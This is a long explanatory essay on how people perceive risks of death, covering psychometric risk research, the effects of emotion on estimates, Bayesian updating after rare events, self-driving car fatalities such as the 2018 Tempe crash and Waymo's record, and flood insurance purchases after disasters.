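Longer studies of persuasion don't show the same widening gap. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and questioned people again 1 to 180 days later. Stories were slightly more persuasive overall, by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, an increase that could easily be chance. For beliefs alone, without attitudes and intentions, they found no reliable advantage at either time. The later estimate was 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.34, so a modest advantage remains possible.

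Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies compared stories with different kinds of messages. A brochure about the dangers of smoking gives reasons and examples, which people can remember much as they remember a story, whereas Graeber and colleagues' statistics were only counts. Almost all 14 studies were about health, and they did not necessarily measure beliefs about how often something happens. The closest evidence on deaths is still the carjacking experiment, which followed its readers for a week.

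## Why do some kinds of death cause more fear than others?

People can judge the yearly deaths from a danger fairly well and still fear it out of proportion to that number. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that laypeople's estimates of how many people a technology kills each year were somewhat like the technical estimates. Experts' ratings of a technology's risk followed the death tolls, but laypeople's ratings didn't follow even their own estimates of deaths.

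### What people rated

To find out what else laypeople had in mind, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants scored the risk of dying from each one, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the rest relative to it, so 20 meant twice as risky. Others scored the benefits to society in the same way.

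Everyone then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales: how voluntary the risk is, how soon it causes harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent death, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and dread. The dread scale asked whether people can think about the risk calmly or fear it as a gut reaction.

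Many of the nine scales overlap. For example, people who rate a risk as new also tend to rate it as poorly understood. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a few combined ones. The researchers averaged each activity's ratings across people, calculated the correlation between each pair of scales over the 30 activities, and looked for the smallest number of underlying scores, or factors, that would reproduce those correlations. Each scale has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 showing how strongly they are linked.

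Two factors were enough to summarize how people rated risks. Researchers usually call them dread risk, which combines dread, catastrophe, fatality and lack of control, and unknown risk, which combines newness, delayed harm and poor understanding. This grouping comes from later surveys by the team behind the 1978 study. The 1978 result was less clear, with dread loading on both factors (0.67 on the first and 0.60 on the second) and lack of control grouped with the unknown characteristics.

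Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The order of the 30 activities by perceived risk had changed little (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the scales again formed two factors, this time with dread and lack of control together. These are some of the average ratings:

| Scale | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
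|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (1–7) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Controllable (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Kills many at once (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Unknown to those exposed (1–7) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Risk of dying (least risky = 10) | 64 | 34 | 50 | 20 |

In the older surveys, nuclear power was both dreaded and unknown, commercial aviation was dreaded but well understood, and cars were well understood and not dreaded. By 2013, nuclear power had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor. Commercial aviation still ranked second on dread, although it was dreaded much less than in 1978.

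The last row of the table shows that dread is not the same as a belief about death tolls. People dreaded flying much more than driving, yet they rated driving as riskier. That order is correct, but their ratings of 50 for driving and 34 for flying greatly understated the real gap in deaths. They got the order wrong for nuclear power, which they rated as riskier than cars. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, while accidents at American nuclear power stations have killed almost nobody.

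An airliner crashed at San Francisco a month before Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, and they suggest that recent news may have made some activities seem more catastrophic. Their data give this idea little support. The catastrophe rating for small private planes rose by two points between the surveys, but commercial aviation, the kind of flying involved in the crash, fell on the dread factor.

### How much the two factors explain

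In the 2013 data, dread and unknown risk together accounted for 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 activities. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thinks such figures are badly misleading. His *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) estimates that the model explains only about 20 percent of the variation in the raw data. His earlier article, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, calls the higher figures a "statistical illusion" created by analysing averages.

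Averaging ratings across people can make the factors explain a larger share of the variance, as an invented example shows. Suppose differences between activities contribute 1 unit of variance to people's ratings of risk, and disagreement between people about the same activity contributes 3. Suppose also that the factors account for 80 percent of the differences between activities and none of the disagreement. Averaging over a large group removes the disagreement, so the factors explain 80 percent of the variance that is left. In the raw ratings they explain 0.8 units out of 4, or 20 percent. The factors can therefore largely explain why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than bicycles, yet poorly predict any one person's answer.

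Slovic and colleagues had looked for this problem in their own data. For each hazard, they checked whether those of their 95 lay participants who gave it higher scores on a scale also thought it riskier. For most scales there was no link. People who dreaded a hazard more did tend to see it as riskier, but the correlation reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. The researchers expected low correlations, partly because single ratings are noisy and partly because a scale can't explain differences in perceived risk among people who give the same rating, as would happen if everyone dreaded nuclear power equally.

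Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, point out that most critics of the paradigm stopped averaging ratings across people and, at the same time, switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the usual factors explained individuals' ratings better than researchers had thought.

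Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, also argues that researchers have measured dread badly and that novelty matters little. The first criticism looks fair, because the dread question asks whether "people" dread a risk, so respondents can report the risk's reputation rather than their own feelings. The 2013 results on novelty are mixed. With the other eight scales held constant, newer activities were rated as riskier, but so were activities whose dangers were well understood by the people exposed to them.

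The factors are therefore useful for describing which hazards a population fears, but they don't show that dread causes the fear. People rated both in one sitting and may have given high scores on every scale to whatever they already disliked.

### One sad story and many estimates

An experiment can test the effect of a feeling separately from the effect of the danger that caused it. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of one person's death, from a cause such as leukaemia, fire or homicide, and then estimate how many people die each year from a range of causes.

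People who read a tragic report gave higher estimates of deaths than people who hadn't, and the increase was about as large for unrelated causes as for the one in the report. Johnson and Tversky had expected a pattern like the one the availability heuristic implies. If readers judged by the instances they recalled, a report of a murder should have raised estimates of murder most, other violent deaths somewhat and leukaemia hardly at all. In a later experiment, the increase extended to events that kill nobody, such as bankruptcy and divorce. A happy story lowered estimates across the board by a similar amount.

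A story about a fire does not help someone remember bankruptcies, so Johnson and Tversky concluded that the reports had worked by changing people's mood. Memory may still have played a part, because people in a low mood can find it easier to recall unhappy things of every kind. But the results rule out the simpler idea that readers counted the death in the story as one more example of its cause.

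Other researchers have also found that mood affects judgments of risk, but the effect can depend on the specific emotion. Wright and Bower (1992), in *Mood Effects on Subjective Probability Assessment*, found that sad people judged bad events more likely and good events less likely than people in a neutral mood did, while happy people did the reverse. But DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, found that sadness mainly raised estimates of sad events and anger mainly raised estimates of angering ones, which is closer to the pattern Johnson and Tversky had expected but failed to find. After the attacks of September 11, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, made some members of a national sample of 973 Americans more fearful and others angrier. Fear raised their estimates of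 risk and anger lowered them. The effect of a reported death on perceived risk therefore probably depends on whether it leaves people frightened, sad or angry.

Pachur's 2024 reanalysis compared only ranks, so a general rise in estimates would not show up in it. Such a rise also can't explain why people would overestimate murders in particular.

Real events sometimes spread fear more selectively. Slovic and colleagues describe Johnson and Tversky's remarks that, after somebody poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, the public seemed to become afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, which would have been just as easy to tamper with. That looks more like reasoning from similarity than a change of mood, although nobody ran a controlled comparison.

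### The affect heuristic and probability neglect

Slovic and others later developed the affect heuristic, a general account of how feelings shape risk judgements. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* contrasts "risk as feelings", a fast and intuitive reaction to danger, with "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. The heuristic predicts that people who like a technology will think it both safer and more useful, because both judgements come from the same feeling. In one experiment, the tendency to see high benefits and low risks together grew stronger when people had little time to answer, as expected if hurried people rely more on feelings. In another, information meant to make people feel better or worse about a technology shifted their judgements of both its risks and its benefits.

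Perceived risk and benefit were almost unrelated across the 30 activities in the psychometric surveys. This doesn't contradict the affect heuristic, which concerns how one person judges both, because each participant in 2013 scored only risks or only benefits. But it limits how much the heuristic can explain about why society fears one activity more than another. Pachur's Swiss data also suggest that feelings matter less for estimates of how many people die.

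The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew a stronger conclusion in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong emotion, Sunstein argues, people attend to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. The main evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of losing $20, or the same chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

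| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose 99-fold, people would pay 18 times as much to protect their money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. If fear of death works the same way, telling a nervous passenger that the risk is one in 40 million rather than one in 400,000 may do very little to reassure them.

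In another of their experiments, 70 percent of people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they could be certain of either, but 65 percent preferred the kiss when there was only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, put this question to more than 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, so that result hasn't had the same large-scale test.

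Emotion may not be the reason for the shock result either. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that a sum of money is easy to multiply by a probability and other outcomes are not. A 1 percent chance of losing $20 works out to a loss of about 20 cents, but a shock has no price to multiply. Sunstein's own experiment has a similar weakness. Law students said what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from drinking water, and a tenfold difference in the risk changed the average offer by much less than tenfold, whether they had read a vivid or a plain description of the cancer. People are often insensitive to tiny probabilities even when nothing has frightened them.

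### Are many deaths at once worse?

Some risk analysts have tried to turn the fear of disasters into a formula. The social cost of an accident that kills N people, on this view, is

cost = Nᵃ

where a is greater than 1. If a is 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people costs 100^1.5, or 1,000 units, while 100 accidents that kill one person each cost only 100.

Slovic and colleagues rejected this formula. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, and researchers expected few if any later cancer deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and greatly increased the cost of building reactors. No formula based on deaths could have predicted that. The researchers also asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. The grief they thought each accident would cause rose with the number killed. But how much they expected to worry over the next few days,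 and how much money they thought should go towards preventing another accident, depended on whether the accident suggested that more might follow. They rated a design fault in the steering of a new car much higher on this measure than a bus skidding on ice. The sample was tiny, but the pattern fits the reaction to Three Mile Island.

A more direct test is to ask people to compare one large accident with several small ones. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that people in London valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50 percent more than preventing one on the roads. The extra value came mainly from features such as passengers' lack of control, and hardly at all from the possibility that one accident could kill many people.

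Fear may follow a different pattern from these considered judgements about spending. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments in several countries. People feared an event that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but they feared one that could kill 1,000 no more than one that could kill 100, although the formula predicts a further rise. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero attribute this ceiling to the size of a typical social circle, since few people stay in active contact with more than about 100 others.

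In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) discusses a closely related explanation for the fear of dread risks, which are unlikely events that kill many people at one time. Losing many members at once could have threatened the survival of a small band of hunter-gatherers, so humans may have evolved to learn such fears after a single event. Gigerenzer also considers two other explanations, that people don't know the statistics and that they fear what they can't control, and finds none of the three sufficient. For example, a car passenger has little more control than someone on a plane, but usually feels little fear.

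Past experience probably matters too. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for only two months. The drop in Americans' flying after September 11 was larger and lasted longer. Gigerenzer suggests that decades of terrorism had made such attacks seem less exceptional in Spain, though the Madrid attack also killed far fewer people.

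### Is the fear a mistake?

Slovic has long argued that the public is not irrational about risk. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) list features of a risk that death rates don't measure, including whether people chose it, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, whether it threatens future generations, how easily it could be reduced, and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. Someone who considers these features may have the facts right and still rank dangers differently from an expert who counts only deaths. Slovic and colleagues also note that experts disagreed about reactor safety and had been wrong about radiation before, as when they irradiated children's enlarged tonsils.

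Sunstein replied in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected work. He accepts that some deaths are worse than others, for example because they involve more suffering, and that fear is a harm governments may have reason to reduce. But he thinks many public fears rest on quick emotional reactions and factual mistakes rather than a richer set of values. A government that follows them will spend heavily on frightening dangers and neglect ones that kill more people. He therefore wants officials to compare costs and benefits as a check on fear.

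Part of the dispute becomes clearer with a risk index that Fischhoff, Watson and Hope developed for comparing energy technologies, which Slovic and colleagues describe. It is a weighted sum,

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x measures something people care about, such as deaths or dread, and each w is its weight. Suppose technology A kills 10 people a year and scores 2 for dread, while B kills 4 and scores 9. Counting deaths alone, A is worse, by 10 to 4. If a point of dread counts as much as a death, B is worse, by 13 to 12. Nobody can settle the right weight by measurement, and this is Slovic's point. Sunstein's main complaint is that people get the x's wrong, and sometimes the facts can show it. The index can't separate the two completely, because a mistaken belief about deaths may also raise the dread score.

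Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but *Facts vs. Fears* reports that people dreaded only nuclear power and often underestimated the risks of X-rays. Consent and fairness explain part of this, because a patient accepts an X-ray for their own benefit, while a power station's neighbours may have had no say. But opponents of nuclear power also made a factual prediction. They expected a serious accident within their lifetimes that might kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. The worst reactor accident so far, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within months, and a forum of United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed groups. Other projections, covering more of Europe, run to tens of thousands, still well below what the opponents feared.

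Sunstein's account better explains Johnson and Tversky's experiment, because views about consent or fairness give people no reason to raise their estimates of deaths from disease after reading about a fire. Slovic's account better explains the London findings, in which people put a higher value on preventing Underground deaths after thinking about who has control.

Consent can't explain the dread of flying, because the Americans surveyed in 2013 rated flying and driving as about equally voluntary. But they saw flying as less controllable and far more likely to kill many people at once. A passenger who dislikes being helpless may reasonably prefer to drive, and accident statistics can't prove that preference wrong. If the passenger believes that having no control makes the flight more likely to be fatal, however, the base rate is good evidence against that belief, because it already includes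 every flight on which the passengers had no control.

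## How much should one death change an estimate of risk?

Learning of a death should usually raise a person's estimate of how often that danger kills. How far it should rise depends mainly on how much the person already knew. An airline crash adds one event to a record of many billions of passenger-miles, whereas the first death involving a new kind of vehicle may come after only a few million. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

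### Giving every year equal weight

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, applies the rule to homeowners who are judging the chance of a flood. In each year a flood either happens or doesn't, and the chance is the same every year. Full-information updating, which gives every past year equal weight, estimates that chance as

estimate = (S + a) ÷ (t + a + b)

where S is the number of years with a flood and t is the number of years observed. The numbers a and b describe what the person believed at the start. Their first guess is a ÷ (a + b), and a + b is the number of years of evidence that the guess is worth to them. With a = 1 and b = 9, someone starts from 10 percent and holds that belief as firmly as if they had watched for ten years and seen one flood.

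After 50 years with five floods, the estimate is (5 + 1) ÷ (50 + 10), which is still 10 percent. If a flood comes the next year, it rises to 7 ÷ 61, or 11.5 percent. A year without a flood would lower it to 9.8 percent. The estimate moves nine times as far after a flood as after a quiet year, so reacting more to disasters than to their absence isn't a bias in itself.

The rise after an event is

change = (1 − old estimate) ÷ (t + a + b + 1)

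so it shrinks as the record gets longer. Someone with no record at all would go from 10 to 18 percent after one flood. After ten years with one flood, another would take them to 14 percent, and after 500 years with fifty floods, to only 10.2 percent.

### Giving recent years more weight

People may instead treat old observations as if they had partly forgotten them. In discounted updating, an observation k years old has weight d^k. If d is 0.8, last year counts as 0.8 of a year, the year before as 0.64, and a year a decade ago as about 0.11. The formula stays the same, except that S becomes the total weight of the years with floods and t the total weight of all the years. When d is 1, this is the same as full-information updating.

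With d = 0.8, fifty years of records have a total weight of only 5. When floods come one year in ten, their total weight averages 0.5, and with that value the estimate is (0.5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 10), or 10 percent. By the time of the next flood, the 0.5 has faded to 0.4, and the new flood adds 1. The estimate jumps to (1.4 + 1) ÷ 15, or 16 percent. Here is what happens if no more floods follow:

| | Full-information estimate | Discounted estimate |
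|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Just after the flood | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| One quiet year later | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| Three quiet years later | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Five quiet years later | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Ten quiet years later | 9.9% | 7.7% |

If the risk is constant, discounting older years wastes information. The estimate is too high after a flood and too low after a long quiet spell, when it approaches 6.7 percent. It also keeps fluctuating, because the record never carries more weight than five years of data, however long it gets. But Gallagher found that insurance purchases after floods fit discounted updating better.

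### When a large change is justified

Full-information updating assumes that the risk is constant, that one year's events don't affect the next year's, and that every event is equally informative. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a single event may justify a much larger change in the estimate.

If builders have paved the land upstream of a town since the 1960s, floods from that decade are poor evidence about next year's risk, and it makes sense to give them less weight. The best value of d, the share of its weight an observation keeps each year, depends on how fast the risk is changing. At 0.8, an observation loses half its weight in about three years, which would suit a danger that can change a lot within a few years.

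Events can also come in clusters, as aftershocks and cases of infectious disease do. A danger might strike in 10 percent of years overall, but in 28 percent of the years that follow a strike and 8 percent of the years that follow a quiet year. Someone who raises their estimate for the next year to 28 percent after a strike, and lowers it to 8 percent after one quiet year, would then be right.

Gallagher found little sign that either of these reasons applied to American floods. In a statistical test, large floods didn't come in runs, and officials had changed very few communities' flood maps since first drawing them. But the test covered 18 years, so it could have missed a slow change in risk.

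A death can also reveal a fault that nobody knew about. Slovic uses the term "signal value" for what an accident suggests about the chance of further accidents. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, for example, people worried more about faulty steering in a new car than about a bus that skidded on ice.

Bayes' rule can represent a death's signal value by weighing two explanations. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a new car model is sound and will be involved in one death per 100 million miles, but sees a 1 percent chance that a hidden fault will raise the rate to 50. Their average estimate is about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. An early death is 50 times as likely if the fault exists, so after one death they should put the chance of a fault at about 34 percent. Their average estimate then rises to about 17, nearly twelve times what it was.

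The cause investigators find then matters more than the fact that the death happened. If a drunk driver ran into the car, the estimate should fall back to about 1.5, but if the steering failed, it should rise to nearly 50. An accident can have high signal value without killing anyone, as Three Mile Island did. People who don't understand a technology may also wrongly take an ordinary mishap as proof that the whole design is unsafe.

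### The Tempe death

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in self-driving mode, with a human safety driver in the driver's seat. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles in autonomous mode before the fatal crash, a distance American drivers cover about every 30 seconds. One death in 3 million miles is a rate of 33 per 100 million miles, nearly 30 times the rate of about 1.2 on American roads at the time. A rate of 33 would be a reasonable estimate of the cars' risk only for someone who had no idea beforehand how dangerous a car could be.

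Someone who expected self-driving cars to be about as deadly as other cars should have arrived at a much lower number. For deaths per mile, the formula becomes

estimate = (deaths + shape) ÷ (miles + shape ÷ starting estimate)

The shape, like a in the flood formula, is the number of deaths' worth of evidence behind the starting belief. (The name comes from the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use to describe uncertainty about a rate.) Take an invented starting estimate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a shape of 0.5, which makes the belief a weak one. With miles counted in units of 100 million, the estimate after the Tempe death is

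(1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.03 + 0.5 ÷ 1.2) = 3.4

This estimate is three times what it was just before the death, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 10. The estimate also depends heavily on the shape. A shape of 5, which represents much more confidence that self-driving cars were like other cars, gives an estimate of only 1.4, while a shape of 0.1 gives 9.7. Three million miles of driving can't show which starting belief was better.

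The death also had a high signal value. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Every car running that software had the same fault. A human driver's failure to notice a pedestrian is much weaker evidence about other drivers.

### Fear of self-driving cars, 2017 to 2026

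AAA, the American drivers' association, asked people in late 2017 and again after the Tempe crash whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the share who said yes rose from 63 to 73 percent. Several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal, happened between the two polls, so the polls can't isolate the effect of Herzberg's death.

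| AAA survey | Share afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, compared with 10 points after the death in Tempe (Automotive Fleet, 2023). Yet *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that companies reported no fatal crashes of highly automated vehicles to federal regulators between July 2021 and December 2024. Other news may have frightened people, such as crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver to pay attention. The survey figures are only roughly comparable, because about a quarter of people in the 2025 survey neither trusted nor feared self-driving cars.

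These surveys measured concern, so even a large rise after Tempe doesn't show that people overestimated the death rate.

Trust has grown slowly since then. According to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), 13 percent of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Over a longer period, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that people had become less comfortable with fully self-driving taxis and worried most often about a malfunction.

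*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports the newest national figures, from a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Twenty-five percent said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The share was 72 percent among the 7 percent who had already ridden in one and 21 percent among everyone else. A ride may reassure people by giving them evidence of their own, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take one.

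### A longer record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now has by far the longest public record of driverless driving in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 90 times the distance Uber's cars had covered before the Tempe crash. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar city streets.

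Independent researchers also find that Waymo's cars crash less. Teoh and colleagues read robotaxi companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. These judgements are subjective, but they make the comparison fairer, because the companies had to report even tiny bumps that most drivers would ignore.

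Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for them because its cars haven't driven far enough. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about 3.3 deaths over 271 million miles, and it would have two or fewer about 37 percent of the time. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Their record is so far poor evidence of how they would do on country roads.

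### Deaths the car did not cause

People have died in at least three crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. The earliest was in San Francisco in January 2025, and the incident tracker Humanoid Liability calls it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit a slowing Waymo from behind and was thrown in front of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

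Federal crash reports record the worst injury to anyone in the crash, whoever caused it. The report on the Tempe motorcyclist, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, is labelled "Fatality", although the Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour and slowing for a pedestrian. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a similar case from July 2026. A driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, so the pedestrian's serious injury is in Waymo's crash report.

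Waymo's comparison with human drivers also ignores fault, but it includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo, so it can leave out crashes the car helped cause. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge because it wasn't qualified to drive on freeways. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and would have excluded it even if someone had died.

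Both rules make sense when the aim is to compare rates. Human drivers' crash statistics include drivers who did nothing wrong and leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so treating Waymo's cars differently would bias the result. (The unit matters too. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100.)

Fault matters much more to someone who wants to know how well the car drives. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo. Two more didn't involve contact with the Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four.

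The choice of which deaths to count can change an estimate several-fold. Starting from the same belief as in the Tempe example, and assuming the San Francisco and Tempe deaths were the only ones by June 2026, counting both gives (2 + 0.5) ÷ (2.713 + 0.417), or 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. Counting neither gives 0.16, which isn't comparable with the human rate because that rate includes crashes the driver didn't cause. If a Waymo then clearly caused a death, the 0.16 would rise to 0.48. The estimate would triple, as it did after the 2018 death, but the increase would be only about 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 in 2018.

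Waymo's record also combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Combining them is like full-information updating, and a critic could reasonably argue for giving older versions less weight. But a new version doesn't always remove an old fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix.

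Regulators can act on an incident's signal value before anyone dies. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June after Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that in November, after more encounters with construction zones, California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and ordered the company to stop driving on freeways. A few incidents like these barely affect a crash rate based on 271 million miles, but they can reveal a fault that thousands of cars share.

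### Viscusi's defence of ordinary judgement

The economist Kip Viscusi, who analysed the Phoenix survey of death estimates with Hakes, argues that many apparent errors about risk are sensible uses of limited information. On this account, people treat an official figure as one more piece of evidence and average it with what they already believed:

perceived risk = (u × prior belief + v × stated risk) ÷ (u + v)

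where u and v are the weights they give to each. Suppose someone believes that new medicines kill about 10 users in a million, and then reads that a particular one kills 1 in a million. If they trust both numbers equally, they will estimate 5.5 in a million. That is more than five times the stated risk, but it's a reasonable answer if official figures for new medicines are sometimes wrong. The same averaging would also produce compression.

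Gallagher, citing Viscusi, notes that even a large, immediate change in beliefs after a disaster can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who moved to a town five years ago and knows nothing about its earlier floods has only five years of evidence. If they start from a = 1 and b = 9, five years without a flood lower their estimate to 6.7 percent, and one flood then raises it to 12.5 percent. Looking up the older floods would give them a better estimate, but it may not be worth the effort.

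This defence can make almost any change in belief look rational if an economist may choose the starting belief afterwards. Different shapes for the starting belief gave estimates from 1.4 to 9.7 for the same death in Tempe. To test the defence, researchers need to measure what people believed, and how confidently, before the event.

Some findings don't fit rational updating, whatever people believed at the start. Johnson and Tversky's readers raised even their estimates of bankruptcy after reading about one person's death, though the death was no evidence about bankruptcy. In the carjacking experiment, readers were given the correct rates and still gave answers that followed the two cases. They had the information they needed, though they may have distrusted it.

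People who learn about deaths from the news should also consider how likely they were to hear of one anyway. Tornadoes kill about 90 Americans in a typical year. People would hear about a tornado death at some point in the year even if that number doubled, so hearing about one is almost no evidence that tornadoes have become more dangerous. Self-driving cars are different because nearly every death involving one is news. Teoh and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that no fatal crash had gone unreported, since one would have attracted so much media attention. A year without such a story is therefore evidence of safety, although it is easy to overlook.

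Repeated coverage of the same death can also mislead people. If someone had heard about the Tempe crash five times and counted each report as a separate death, the formula would have given them 12 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 3.4. People who judge risk by what comes to mind may make a similar mistake without noticing.

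## How do beliefs and precautions change after a fatal event, and for how long?

To find out how a disaster changes people's beliefs, researchers need to have measured those beliefs beforehand, but nobody knows when a disaster will come. Flood insurance records in the United States partly solve this problem, because the federal government counts the policies in each community every year. Gallagher used these counts to follow communities for more than a decade after they flooded.

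Flood insurance is the best-measured case of a reaction to a rare disaster growing and then fading. It is only indirect evidence about reactions to deaths, because many floods kill nobody and the insurance pays for damaged property. Buying it is also a precaution, which may not reflect a change in belief.

### Nine percent more policies

Gallagher studied 643 floods between 1990 and 2007 that led to presidential disaster declarations. Ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy at a price the government sets. That price doesn't go up when a house floods, and it barely changed in real terms over the period, so a price change is unlikely to explain a jump in purchases after a flood.

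Before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person in a community followed the trend in the rest of the state. It rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood, and the increase peaked at 9 percent a year later. The number then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its starting level. When a community flooded again, the rise and fall repeated. Cheap and expensive floods had the same effect, so people don't seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does.

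The 9 percent is a share of existing policies. In an invented town of 1,000 homes with 100 insured, nine more households would buy insurance and 891 would still have none. (Gallagher counted a community as flooded if the government paid for even one piece of public repair work there, so many of these households had probably stayed dry.)

### Floods on the local news

Gallagher also looked at unflooded communities that received the same local television stations as flooded ones. After a flood, these communities bought about 3 percent more policies, a third of the increase in flooded places, and the effect lasted six years. Between 2003 and 2007, stations in television markets with a declared flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere.

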